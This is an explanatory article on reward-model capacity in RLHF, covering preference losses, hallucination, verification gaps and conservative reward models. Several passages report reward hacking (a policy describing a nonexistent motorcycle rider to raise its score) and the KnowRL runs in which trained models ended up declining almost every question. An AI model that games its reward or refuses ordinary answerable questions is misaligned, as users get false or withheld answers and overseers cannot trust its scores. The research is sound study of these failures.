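# Reward-model capacity in RLHF, and how stronger models and outside facts are used to raise it

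## How RLHF scores answers and where the reward model comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as a helpful reply or a faithful summary. People compare answers in pairs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

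RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now part of a longer sequence that developers call post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) describes a sequence in which supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, RLHF and related methods fit its answers to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. A program can run code or compare a number with an answer key, but it cannot check most sentences in a biography or a description of a photograph, where the reward model's score is often the only signal.

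### The three stages

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT, using a method that later projects copied.

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by hired labellers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

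To train the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.

The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. During this stage, the labellers' preferences affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. Developers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle.

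### From choices to scores

A labeller supplies a choice and not a number, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

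The function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability, and equal scores give 50%. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that 69% of such comparisons go to A. Training lowers the average, over all preference pairs, of

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the gap the other way, more than twice as strongly.

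Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero, but this is a convention and doesn't change how answers rank.

The loss also has no term for truth. If labellers tend to choose true answers, and true answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model can lower the loss by either checking facts or measuring length. It learns to use whichever such difference between the answers it can detect.

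### What the policy maximises

The policy's training objective has a reward term and a penalty. Training raises the average, over prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model assigns to it. The reward term pulls the policy towards answers that score well. The logarithm grows as the policy makes an answer more probable than the SFT model does. Its average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. InstructGPT's full objective also rewarded ordinary text prediction, because RLHF had worsened results on some public language benchmarks.

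The KL penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used it to keep the policy from drifting too far from the original language model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the danger as degeneration of the policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the penalty also serves to keep the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model trained on. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for instance, involved answers from SFT models. When answers are far from such text, the reward model has to extrapolate, and training can reach over-optimisation, where the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

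The penalty gives little protection against a falsehood that the SFT model already finds likely, since the policy need not move far to write it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, restate the known result that the policy that exactly maximises the objective gives each answer its SFT probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the penalty weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the SFT model writes a true answer and a false one equally often, and the reward model scores the false one 0.8 higher (a 69% preference), the ideal policy writes the false answer about five times as often as the true one when β is 0.5, and nearly 3,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so a mild preference in the reward model can make the policy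 choose the false answer over the true one almost every time.

### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers, which produce a long list of numbers for each token. A final layer converts the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. To make a reward model, developers copy the SFT model's weights and replace the final layer with a small linear layer that converts the last token's list into one number. If the list has 4,096 entries, the new layer needs about 4,000 weights, compared with the billions copied from the SFT model. Training on preference pairs then sets the new layer's weights and adjusts either the copied weights or a small set of added weights.

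"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) initializes the reward model from the language model because a reward model "needs to understand language", which preference data alone could never teach it. Starting both from the same checkpoint also gives the reward model as much knowledge as the model it scores, but no more.

The choice of checkpoint affects how accurate a reward model is. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models, of roughly 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, on one preference dataset. They measured how often each reward model agreed with the labels on a fixed test set, which is called static accuracy. Replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size raised this score by 3% to 14%.

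The same team compared reward models built on different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One built on the raw pretrained version scored 72.9, and one built on a version after supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2. The two scored almost the same on easy chat comparisons, but on hard ones the raw version scored 53.7%, little better than chance, and the fine-tuned version scored 70.8%.

Christian and colleagues studied which of a base model's values, rather than facts, survive preference training. They used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data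 and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two. Christian and colleagues point to the imbalance between pretraining text and preference data, which is smaller by many orders of magnitude.

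This is indirect evidence about knowledge, because one-word answers about values differ from factual errors in long replies. Missing facts are probably harder to fix with comparisons than a slant is. Many preference pairs can counter the same general tendency, but a pair that corrects a date in one biography carries almost no information about the dates in another.

Preference training still has a considerable effect on a reward model's accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one accurate answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%. Two Skywork reward models scored 69.9% and 84.6%. Both were built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the gain of almost 15 points came from later training. However, Malik and colleagues labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed, so an answer with an error that both missed would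 count as accurate. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how reward models judge claims that current models can't check.

### Hallucination and reward hacking

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that the given image or text does not support. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Their SFT model was shown a picture of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the rider's gender. It answered that the rider was a man.

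If a reward model initialized from that SFT model scores "The rider is a man" above "Nobody is riding the motorcycle", perhaps because the first reply answers the question directly, the policy can score higher by describing riders who aren't there. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It doesn't require intent, because PPO reinforces whatever scores well.

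In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. They attributed this to the SFT model it was built from, which was already poor at relating images to words. They called the problem the limited capacity of the reward model.

### What capacity consists of

Capacity here means what a reward model can tell apart. It depends on the facts the model holds, what it can perceive, and the computation it does before scoring. Another picture from Sun and colleagues shows how a model can have one of these without the others. A sign in the picture reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the question is where the photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston. After RLHF, the policy gave a more specific answer, George Bush Intercontinental Airport.

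To score that reply, a reward model needs enough perception to read the sign. The image models in this work took pictures at 256 × 256 or 336 × 336 pixels, and small lettering can become illegible at those sizes. A reward model for text is similarly limited by the length of document it can take in. The model also needs stored facts. Houston has two large passenger airports, so the slogan alone does not establish which one this is, and a sharper image would not help a model that lacks this fact.

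A reward model's capacity also depends on how much computation it does before giving a score. A standard reward model processes the prompt and answer in a single pass and returns a number, so it cannot work through a calculation or compare claims in writing. A judge, which is a general language model that acts as a reward model by writing its verdict in words, can reason at length first. In tests by Malik and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, had the highest mathematics score among the leading models, at 89.8%, compared with 77.6% for the better of the two Skywork models. On factual accuracy, however, Skywork scored 84.6% and Gemini 75.5%. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of written reasoning, but it does show that strength in one kind of checking does not guarantee strength in another.

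The quality of the human labels is a separate issue from the reward model's capacity. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so some of their labels must conflict with what another careful person would have chosen. A reward model with ample capacity will learn the labellers' mistakes too. Limited capacity is a problem when the labels are right but the reward model cannot detect what made them right. If a labeller rejects an answer because the rider does not exist, and the reward model cannot detect that the seat is empty, training will teach it to associate the rejection with some other difference between the two answers, such as tone or length.

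Sun and colleagues asked their labellers to put honesty first and choose the answer with fewer hallucinations. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 of these preferences. They doubted that more labels of the same kind would reliably improve the reward model's judgment, so they instead strengthened the model itself and gave it captions and other facts about the image.

This diagnosis applies well beyond images. The standard recipe makes two copies of one checkpoint and trains one to write answers and the other to score them. It relies on a comparatively small set of human choices to make the scorer useful for judging the writer's answers, even though the scorer may have no more knowledge than the writer.

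## Why a reward model misses factual errors

Developers disagree about whether starting the reward model from the same checkpoint as the chat model prevents hallucination or contributes to it. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's openly released chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The team started their reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that the two would have the same knowledge. They argue that a mismatch could lead training to favour hallucinations. Sun and colleagues, working with image models, instead traced the errors their reward model missed to the weak SFT model it started from.

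Either the policy or the reward model may have a fact that the other lacks. Suppose the question is when a minor painter was born, and the right answer is 1874. If only the policy has this fact, the reward model scores 1874 and 1878 alike, so training does not favor the correct year. If only the reward model has it, the policy guesses, and a correct guess gets a high score. PPO then makes the policy more likely to give exact years in general, including for painters whose dates it does not have. The harm depends on how heavily the reward model penalizes wrong guesses.

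The two arguments are compatible on the first danger. Touvron and colleagues want a reward model that knows at least as much as the policy, and Sun and colleagues object that a copy of the same checkpoint doesn't know anything more. A reward model with all of the policy's knowledge and some of its own would satisfy both, unless the extra knowledge encourages the policy to guess. Touvron and colleagues give their view as the reason for a design choice and report no experiment to support it.

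A small experiment by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, bears on the danger of guessing. They trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and graded the results with FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into single facts and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The untrained model scored 39.1. With retrieved passages to read, the same model scored 55.4. The team then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, in two ways:

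- In one run, the preferred answers came from the model with retrieved passages and the rejected answers from the model without them. FActScore fell from 35.7 to 23.5, and false facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9.
- In the other run, both answers in every pair came from the model without passages, and FActScore decided which was better. The score rose from 37.9 to 41.6, and false facts fell from 21.8 to 20.7.

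Outside facts shaped the preferences in both runs. They hurt when they appeared in text the policy had to imitate, and helped a little when they were used only to rank the policy's own answers. RLHF with PPO resembles the second arrangement, because the policy writes every answer that the reward model scores. This suggests that a reward model can safely use facts that the policy lacks. The evidence is modest because it comes from one small model and one task, and the successful run used FActScore both to choose the pairs and to grade the outcome. It does show that facts the policy lacks are most likely to hurt when they are in the text it imitates. Touvron and colleagues trained their smaller chat models on answers written by the 70B model, which is closer to that arrangement than using a better-informed reward model would be.

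### Checking a fact and stating it

A reward model with no extra knowledge could still be useful if checking an answer were easier than producing one. People often recognise a name they could not recall. If language models do the same, a copy of the SFT model could catch errors that the SFT model makes.

The generation-verification gap measures this advantage. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the accuracy that a model's answers gain when a verifier reweights them. Take one question and many sampled answers. Let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be the weight that the verifier gives, for instance 1 to keep an answer and 0 to discard it. Writing E for the average over the sampled answers,

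gap = E[w·u] / E[w] − E[u].

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right and the verifier keeps 50, of which 25 are right. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 50%, a gap of 10 points. The gap also equals Cov(w, u) / E[w], where Cov is the covariance, so it is positive only if the verifier tends to give more weight to this policy's right answers than to its wrong ones. The gap is measured only on this policy's answers, so skill at catching other models' errors does not increase it.

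The definition also applies to RLHF, where the weight is e^(r/β), the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's SFT probability. If this weight is uncorrelated with whether an answer is true, the gap is zero, and even perfect optimisation does not change accuracy.

Solving a sudoku takes search, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Checking a trivia answer takes knowledge that isn't on the page. If the question is when a treaty was signed and the proposed answer is 1648, the checker needs the same stored fact as the writer.

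Song and colleagues tested both kinds of task on pretrained models without chat training. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged its own answers. For facts, they used 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Twenty-one models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 6% and 46% of these correctly. Using the models' own judgments to favor better answers raised accuracy by at most 0.79 points and often lowered it slightly. Qwen-2 7B, which had that largest gain, gained 4.66 points with the same method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

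The sudoku results only partly matched the theory. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of 288 small puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own checks raised this to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models and Llama 3 70B gained nothing. Even an easy check takes some reasoning, and most of the models could not do it reliably.

The verifier in their factual test gave its verdict as the probability of the single word "Correct", without first reasoning in writing. A written chain of thought can't supply a missing fact, but it might help a model retrieve one that it holds weakly, and this test could not have detected that.

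Song and colleagues studied what happens when one model checks another. Holding the other model fixed in each case, they found that the generation-verification gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute and shrank as the policy's pretraining compute grew, because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to detect. A smaller model checking a larger one did not reliably produce a positive gap. They report this pattern alongside their mathematics results and give no equivalent for factual tasks. It probably holds for facts too, since more pretraining generally means more stored facts, but the mathematics results don't show how large the effect would be.

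Song and colleagues also studied what happens to errors that a verifier misses, by training Qwen-1.5 7B for several rounds on mathematics answers that a fixed verifier had approved. When the verifier was the answer key, the model kept its ability to find a right answer among many attempts. When the verifier was the much larger Qwen-1.5 72B, that ability declined from round to round. They attribute the decline to questions on which the trained model settled on a wrong answer that the larger model accepted. A stronger verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but training still makes the model more likely to give the ones it does accept.

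### Facts that a model can recognise but not state

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute the conclusion that facts have no gap. They point out that nobody can tell how often a given real fact came up during a model's pretraining, so a benchmark of real questions mixes facts at very different stages of learning.

To control the models' exposure to each fact, the researchers invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six subject areas such as medicine and politics. For example, one fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten versions of each fact, making 1,500 training sentences, and trained eight open models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the sentences, they tested whether each model could state the facts, confirm true answers, and reject false ones. The training data contained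 only plain statements and none of the test questions.

In all four model families, models learned to check a fact before they learned to state it. For a time, a model could check facts well above chance while getting almost all open questions wrong. With more training passes, its answers improved and the gap between checking and stating usually closed, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The gap therefore exists in a middle range of exposure, where a model has seen a fact often enough to check it but not often enough to state it. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

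Reward models always come from checkpoints that have had further training, so two follow-up experiments by Davidson and colleagues are relevant to them. In the first, they continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. A reward model might therefore recognise facts that a policy fine-tuned from the same model can no longer state. In the second experiment, they replaced the answer to each invented fact with a new one. The models began stating the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A reward model with this fault would approve outdated claims alongside current ones.

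The team then tested large commercial models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, on real facts from 2002 to 2024: stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

These figures imply that, given a preference pair with one true and one false score, GPT 5.4 would accept only the true one in 70% of cases and only the false one in about 2%. In the rest it would accept both or reject both. With those ties broken at random, it would pick the true score 84% of the time. A model that recognised only the half of the scores it could state, and guessed the rest, would pick correctly 75% of the time. For games of this period, recognising scores it can't state therefore adds about nine points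 to the model's accuracy on pairs.

The gap between stating and checking facts almost disappears when it is averaged over all three kinds of fact and corrected for guessing. GPT 5.4 stated 45% of the facts correctly and checked 73% correctly, a 28-point difference that Davidson and colleagues report without correcting for chance. Guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time, so a model that could state 45% of the facts and guessed on the rest would score 72.5%. The same calculation predicts 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 65% correctly and checked 83% correctly. A tendency to answer yes would not affect this correction, because every true statement in the test has a false counterpart. The commercial models' results therefore fit a gap confined to a middle range better than a large general advantage in checking.

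Davidson and colleagues also attribute the null result on Natural Questions to the models having seen those facts often enough for both abilities to converge. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models answering fewer than half the questions correctly, unless each model had learned some of the facts well and the others hardly at all.

The studies also differ in where the wrong answers came from, which may matter more. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which the model by definition finds likely. Davidson and colleagues made their wrong answers by other means, such as shifting a basketball score by up to ten points, and these are probably easier to reject. A reward model in RLHF scores the policy's own answers, so the test by Song and colleagues, which had the less encouraging result, is the closer match.

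More reasoning did not make up for missing facts. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of facts it could state stayed at 45%. It accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%). The smaller GPT 5.4 mini rejected 43% of false statements, down from 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly better at both accepting true statements and rejecting false ones. Some judges, then, are more likely to approve a claim they cannot check when they reason about it for longer.

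### Mistakes that the two models share

A reward model's error rate on one policy's false claims can be much higher than its average error rate. Suppose a policy writes 100 false claims, and the reward model misses 20% of false claims in general. It would pass about 20 of the 100 if its misses were unrelated to the policy's errors, but it could pass nearly all of them if it mainly misses the kinds of false claims that the policy tends to make. A test set made from other models' errors would not show which of these is happening.

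Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes. Their score compares how often two models choose the same answer with how often two unrelated models of equal accuracy would do so:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree about 81% of the time if they were unrelated. If they agree 95% of the time, their similarity is 0.73. A similarity of zero means that they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

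The team then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects. The judges saw no reference answers, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher marks were deserved, since accurate models resemble an accurate judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

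These judges were general chat models and the questions tested problem-solving as well as recall, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a reward model scoring biographies. The bias is still likely to be at least as strong there, because a reward model and a policy that start from the same checkpoint are nearly identical until their training diverges.

Choosing a model from another company only partly solves this, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of leading models have grown more alike as the models have become more capable. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times the rate that independent errors would produce. For false stock prices the rate was 3.0%, which was 3.3 times the independent rate. Some of the overlap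 must come from obscure games and dates that are hard for any model, but a false claim that both models accept passes both checks whatever the reason.

Using an independent reward model can also have a drawback. Malik and colleagues found that policies trained better with a reward model from their own lineage, though this result concerns training dynamics more than knowledge. For knowledge alone, the case for an unrelated reward model is strong. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two models differed more, which they attribute to complementary knowledge.

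### When the labels favour detail

The labels themselves may not favour true answers. A labeller who compares two fluent biographies without checking every date may well choose the more detailed one, and the reward model will then learn to favour detail whether or not it is true.

Some designs weaken the penalty for small errors further. Touvron and colleagues asked labellers how much better the chosen answer was, and used the reply to set a margin m in the loss:

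loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m ).

A larger margin m pushes the two scores further apart, and clear preferences received larger margins. If a labeller considers a wrong date minor, the loss requires only a small difference in score. The resulting helpfulness model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they had marked one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

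Lin and colleagues tested how training on ordinary preferences affects Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then scored its own answers for how well they followed the instruction, and these scores provided the ordinary preferences. They trained the model with DPO on these preferences, on preferences for factual accuracy, or on both. The table gives the average content of a biography after each kind of training, over 183 people.

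| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Length (SFT = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 100 |
| SFT, then ordinary preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 122 |
| SFT, then factual preferences | 19.8 | 23.9 | 95 |
| SFT, then both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 114 |

Training on ordinary preferences made the biographies 22% longer and added an average of 8.2 false facts and 3.5 correct ones to each. About 70% of the added facts were therefore false, yet the reward still favoured the new material. At the SFT model's original error rate, the extra length alone would have added about six false facts, so length explains roughly three-quarters of the increase.

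The effect was weaker on the team's other two sets of factual questions. On one, correct facts per answer rose from 21.2 to 28.1, while false facts rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. On the other, both counts rose by about six. Biographies may be particularly hard because they require many specific claims about people who are sometimes obscure. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the model given ordinary preference training wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors. The SFT model and the version trained on both kinds of preference wrote shorter ones.

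The team also tested Meta's 70B Llama 2 chat model, which was trained with reward models built on chat checkpoints. Its biographies contained 43.6 false facts and 23.4 correct ones, the most false facts of any model in the comparison. Matching the reward model's knowledge to the policy's was therefore not enough to prevent errors. The result doesn't show that the shared checkpoint caused them, because the model's fine-tuning data also differed from the others'.

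A reward model with perfect knowledge could produce the same pattern. Suppose it adds g to the score for each true claim and subtracts l for each false one. A policy that thinks a claim has probability p of being true gains on average by including it whenever

p·g > (1 − p)·l, which is the same as p > l / (g + l).

If a true detail adds 1 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.25, then including any claim with more than a 20% chance of being true raises the expected score. The policy would add mostly false material, and the reward model would detect every error and still score the longer answer higher on average, because its penalty for errors is too small. A reward model without the facts would also encourage longer answers, because it would give true and false details the same credit. The biographies look alike in the two cases, so counting their errors cannot show which fault produced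 them.

### Telling missing knowledge from missing incentive

The factual preferences in the table came from a reward that splits an answer into single claims, checks each against retrieved text, and returns the percentage that are correct. Training on these preferences alone reduced false facts to 23.9 per biography, but the resulting model won only 40.8% of head-to-head comparisons on general instructions against the model trained on ordinary preferences. Training on both kinds raised the win rate to 51.7%, but with 30.3 false facts per biography.

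Unlike the ordinary reward, this one has access to outside facts and scores accuracy instead of detail. The improvement therefore does not show which of these the ordinary reward lacked. To find out, an experimenter has to change them one at a time.

One test gives the reward model a source passage containing the relevant facts while keeping the original preference for helpful, complete answers. If the model then scores false claims lower, it had been missing those facts. If it still scores the longer, less accurate answer higher, the preference gives it too little incentive to penalize errors. A second test supplies no new facts and asks the same underlying model to judge only accuracy. If the model then finds the errors, it already had the information needed to detect them, but the ordinary reward did not use it.

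Preference pairs can also be chosen so that a preference for detail can't affect the result, by using two answers of equal length and similar tone that differ in a single fact. A reward model that picks the true answer only half the time on such pairs either lacks the facts or hasn't been trained to apply them. Asking the underlying checkpoint about the claims directly would show which. For a cleaner test, an experimenter could teach invented facts, like those Davidson and colleagues used, to one checkpoint and not to another, then train both as reward models on identical labels. The experimenter could then attribute any difference in their choices to whether they had been taught the facts.

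The existing evidence suggests that the cause varies with the task. Sun and colleagues collected labels that put honesty first, so the labels already contained an incentive for accuracy. The errors their reward model missed are therefore better explained by missing knowledge or poor perception. In the biographies, the rise in length suggests that incentives were at least part of the cause, but better incentives alone would probably not have been enough there either. When Song and colleagues asked models to judge only correctness on Natural Questions, the models' verdicts without outside facts barely improved on the answers they already had.

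## What a reward model does with claims it cannot check

A standard reward model scores every answer, even one made up of claims it has no information about. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) investigated where such scores come from in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call an input unfamiliar if it requires knowledge the pretrained model lacks. They found that a fine-tuned model defaults to the typical label of the unfamiliar examples in its training data when it receives such an input.

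### The blind guess

When a training example concerns something the model already knows, fine-tuning can build on that knowledge to predict the label. For examples where the model lacks the knowledge, it can still lower its loss by learning the one response that does best on average across them. Kang and colleagues call this response a "blind guess".

Suppose a reward model outputs s, its probability that a claim is true, and a share q of its unfamiliar training examples carry the label "true". If it gives all of them the same s, its average loss is

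−q · log s − (1 − q) · log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = q. If 70% of the unfamiliar examples are true, the best blind guess is 0.7. The reward model will then tend to give 0.7 to new unfamiliar claims, whether they are true or false.

Kang and colleagues tested whether a model can respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar inputs by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to answer questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. To measure familiarity, they sampled 12 answers per question from the pretrained model and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. In one run, they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". In another, they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions. The first model declined to answer more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined at about the same rate throughout.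 Since both runs used the same number of these labels, the difference came from which questions received them.

The team then trained reward models on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar examples were correct and half were wrong. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one version of the training data and all wrong in the other. As test questions became less familiar, models trained on the first version gave scores closer to 1 for right and wrong answers alike, and models trained on the second gave scores closer to 0.

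Real training data rarely has such one-sided labels, so a reward model's default will usually lie between these extremes. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) repeated their tests of answer-writing models on a second base model, Mistral 7B, and saw the same pattern, but they report no such repeat for reward models. They also note that many real questions are partly familiar, and their account does not predict how models handle these.

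### Why overestimates do more harm

In their later experiments, Kang and colleagues scored long answers by adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true is worth 5p − 3 points on average, so the policy should state it only if p is above 60%.

A reward model that can't check unfamiliar claims applies its default to all of them. Suppose a true claim should add 2 points and a false one should subtract 3, and the policy could add ten claims to a biography, each with a 30% chance of being true. Adding them lowers the true score by 15 points on average, but a reward model that defaults to "true" adds 20 points. If the default is "false", the reward model subtracts 30 points, and the policy learns to leave the claims out, which is correct in this case.

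The second default is wrong when the policy's unfamiliar claims are mostly true. If each of ten claims has an 80% chance of being true, omitting them all loses an expected 10 points. That loss can't exceed the value of what the policy would have said. The loss under the first default has no such limit, because the policy earns another 2 points for every further claim it invents. Training also makes the policy produce more of the claims the reward model overestimates and gradually stop producing those it underestimates. Kang and colleagues point to the same asymmetry in earlier work on offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past actions.

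The argument assumes that the policy can leave a claim out without being penalised as if it were wrong. In another test on MMLU, Kang and colleagues added a fifth option for declining to answer. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3, guessing at random among the four answers was better, averaging −1.75 points, and the trained models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it was better than guessing, and the trained models declined on those questions.

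Rewarding caution too much can produce a policy that rarely answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more accurate. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for declining, and subtracts 1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Every run that used the released learning rate, or skipped an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, ended with the model refusing to answer. The model that KnowRL's developers released declined most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its reported score still rose because the metric excludes refusals.

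### Building a conservative reward model

Kang and colleagues call a reward model conservative if it avoids overestimating unfamiliar claims. They build one in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to perform the task, or show it a few examples in the prompt.
2. Sample its answers to a set of task prompts.
3. Label those answers with their true rewards. Kang and colleagues used FActScore, which obtains its labels by retrieval.
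4. Train a reward model, built on the same pretrained model, on the labelled answers.

When a model knows little about a person, most of what it writes about them is false. Accurate labels for unfamiliar claims are therefore mostly low, so the reward model learns to score such claims low by default, even without deliberately harsh labels.

This works because the model that writes the training answers and the reward model have the same knowledge. Suppose instead that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writes the training answers for a reward model built on the weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-3.5 gets many obscure facts right, and the reward model cannot check them, so it learns that such claims are usually true. During reinforcement learning, it applies the same assumption to the claims of a policy also built on Llama 2 7B, but that policy's claims about obscure subjects are false much more often.

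The argument only requires that the writer of the training answers know no more than the reward model. It would also apply to a reward model that knows more than the policy, as long as its training answers came from a writer like the policy.

Kang and colleagues ran this comparison on two tasks, writing short biographies and summarising the plots of films and books. They trained the standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers and the conservative one on Llama 2 7B's answers to the same prompts, using 10,000 labelled examples per task for each model. Both models split an answer into single facts, predicted whether each was true, and added up the points. The policy was an SFT version of Llama 2 7B, which the team trained further with PPO.

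On new answers from the SFT model, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward for unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one did not. The table gives the average fraction of facts that were true after each kind of training.

| Task | SFT only | RL with standard reward model | RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

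The plot summaries contained roughly 1.2 false facts for every true one after SFT, 0.9 with the standard reward model and 0.25 with the conservative one. The two policies trained with reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative model's improvement over the standard one came from fewer false claims.

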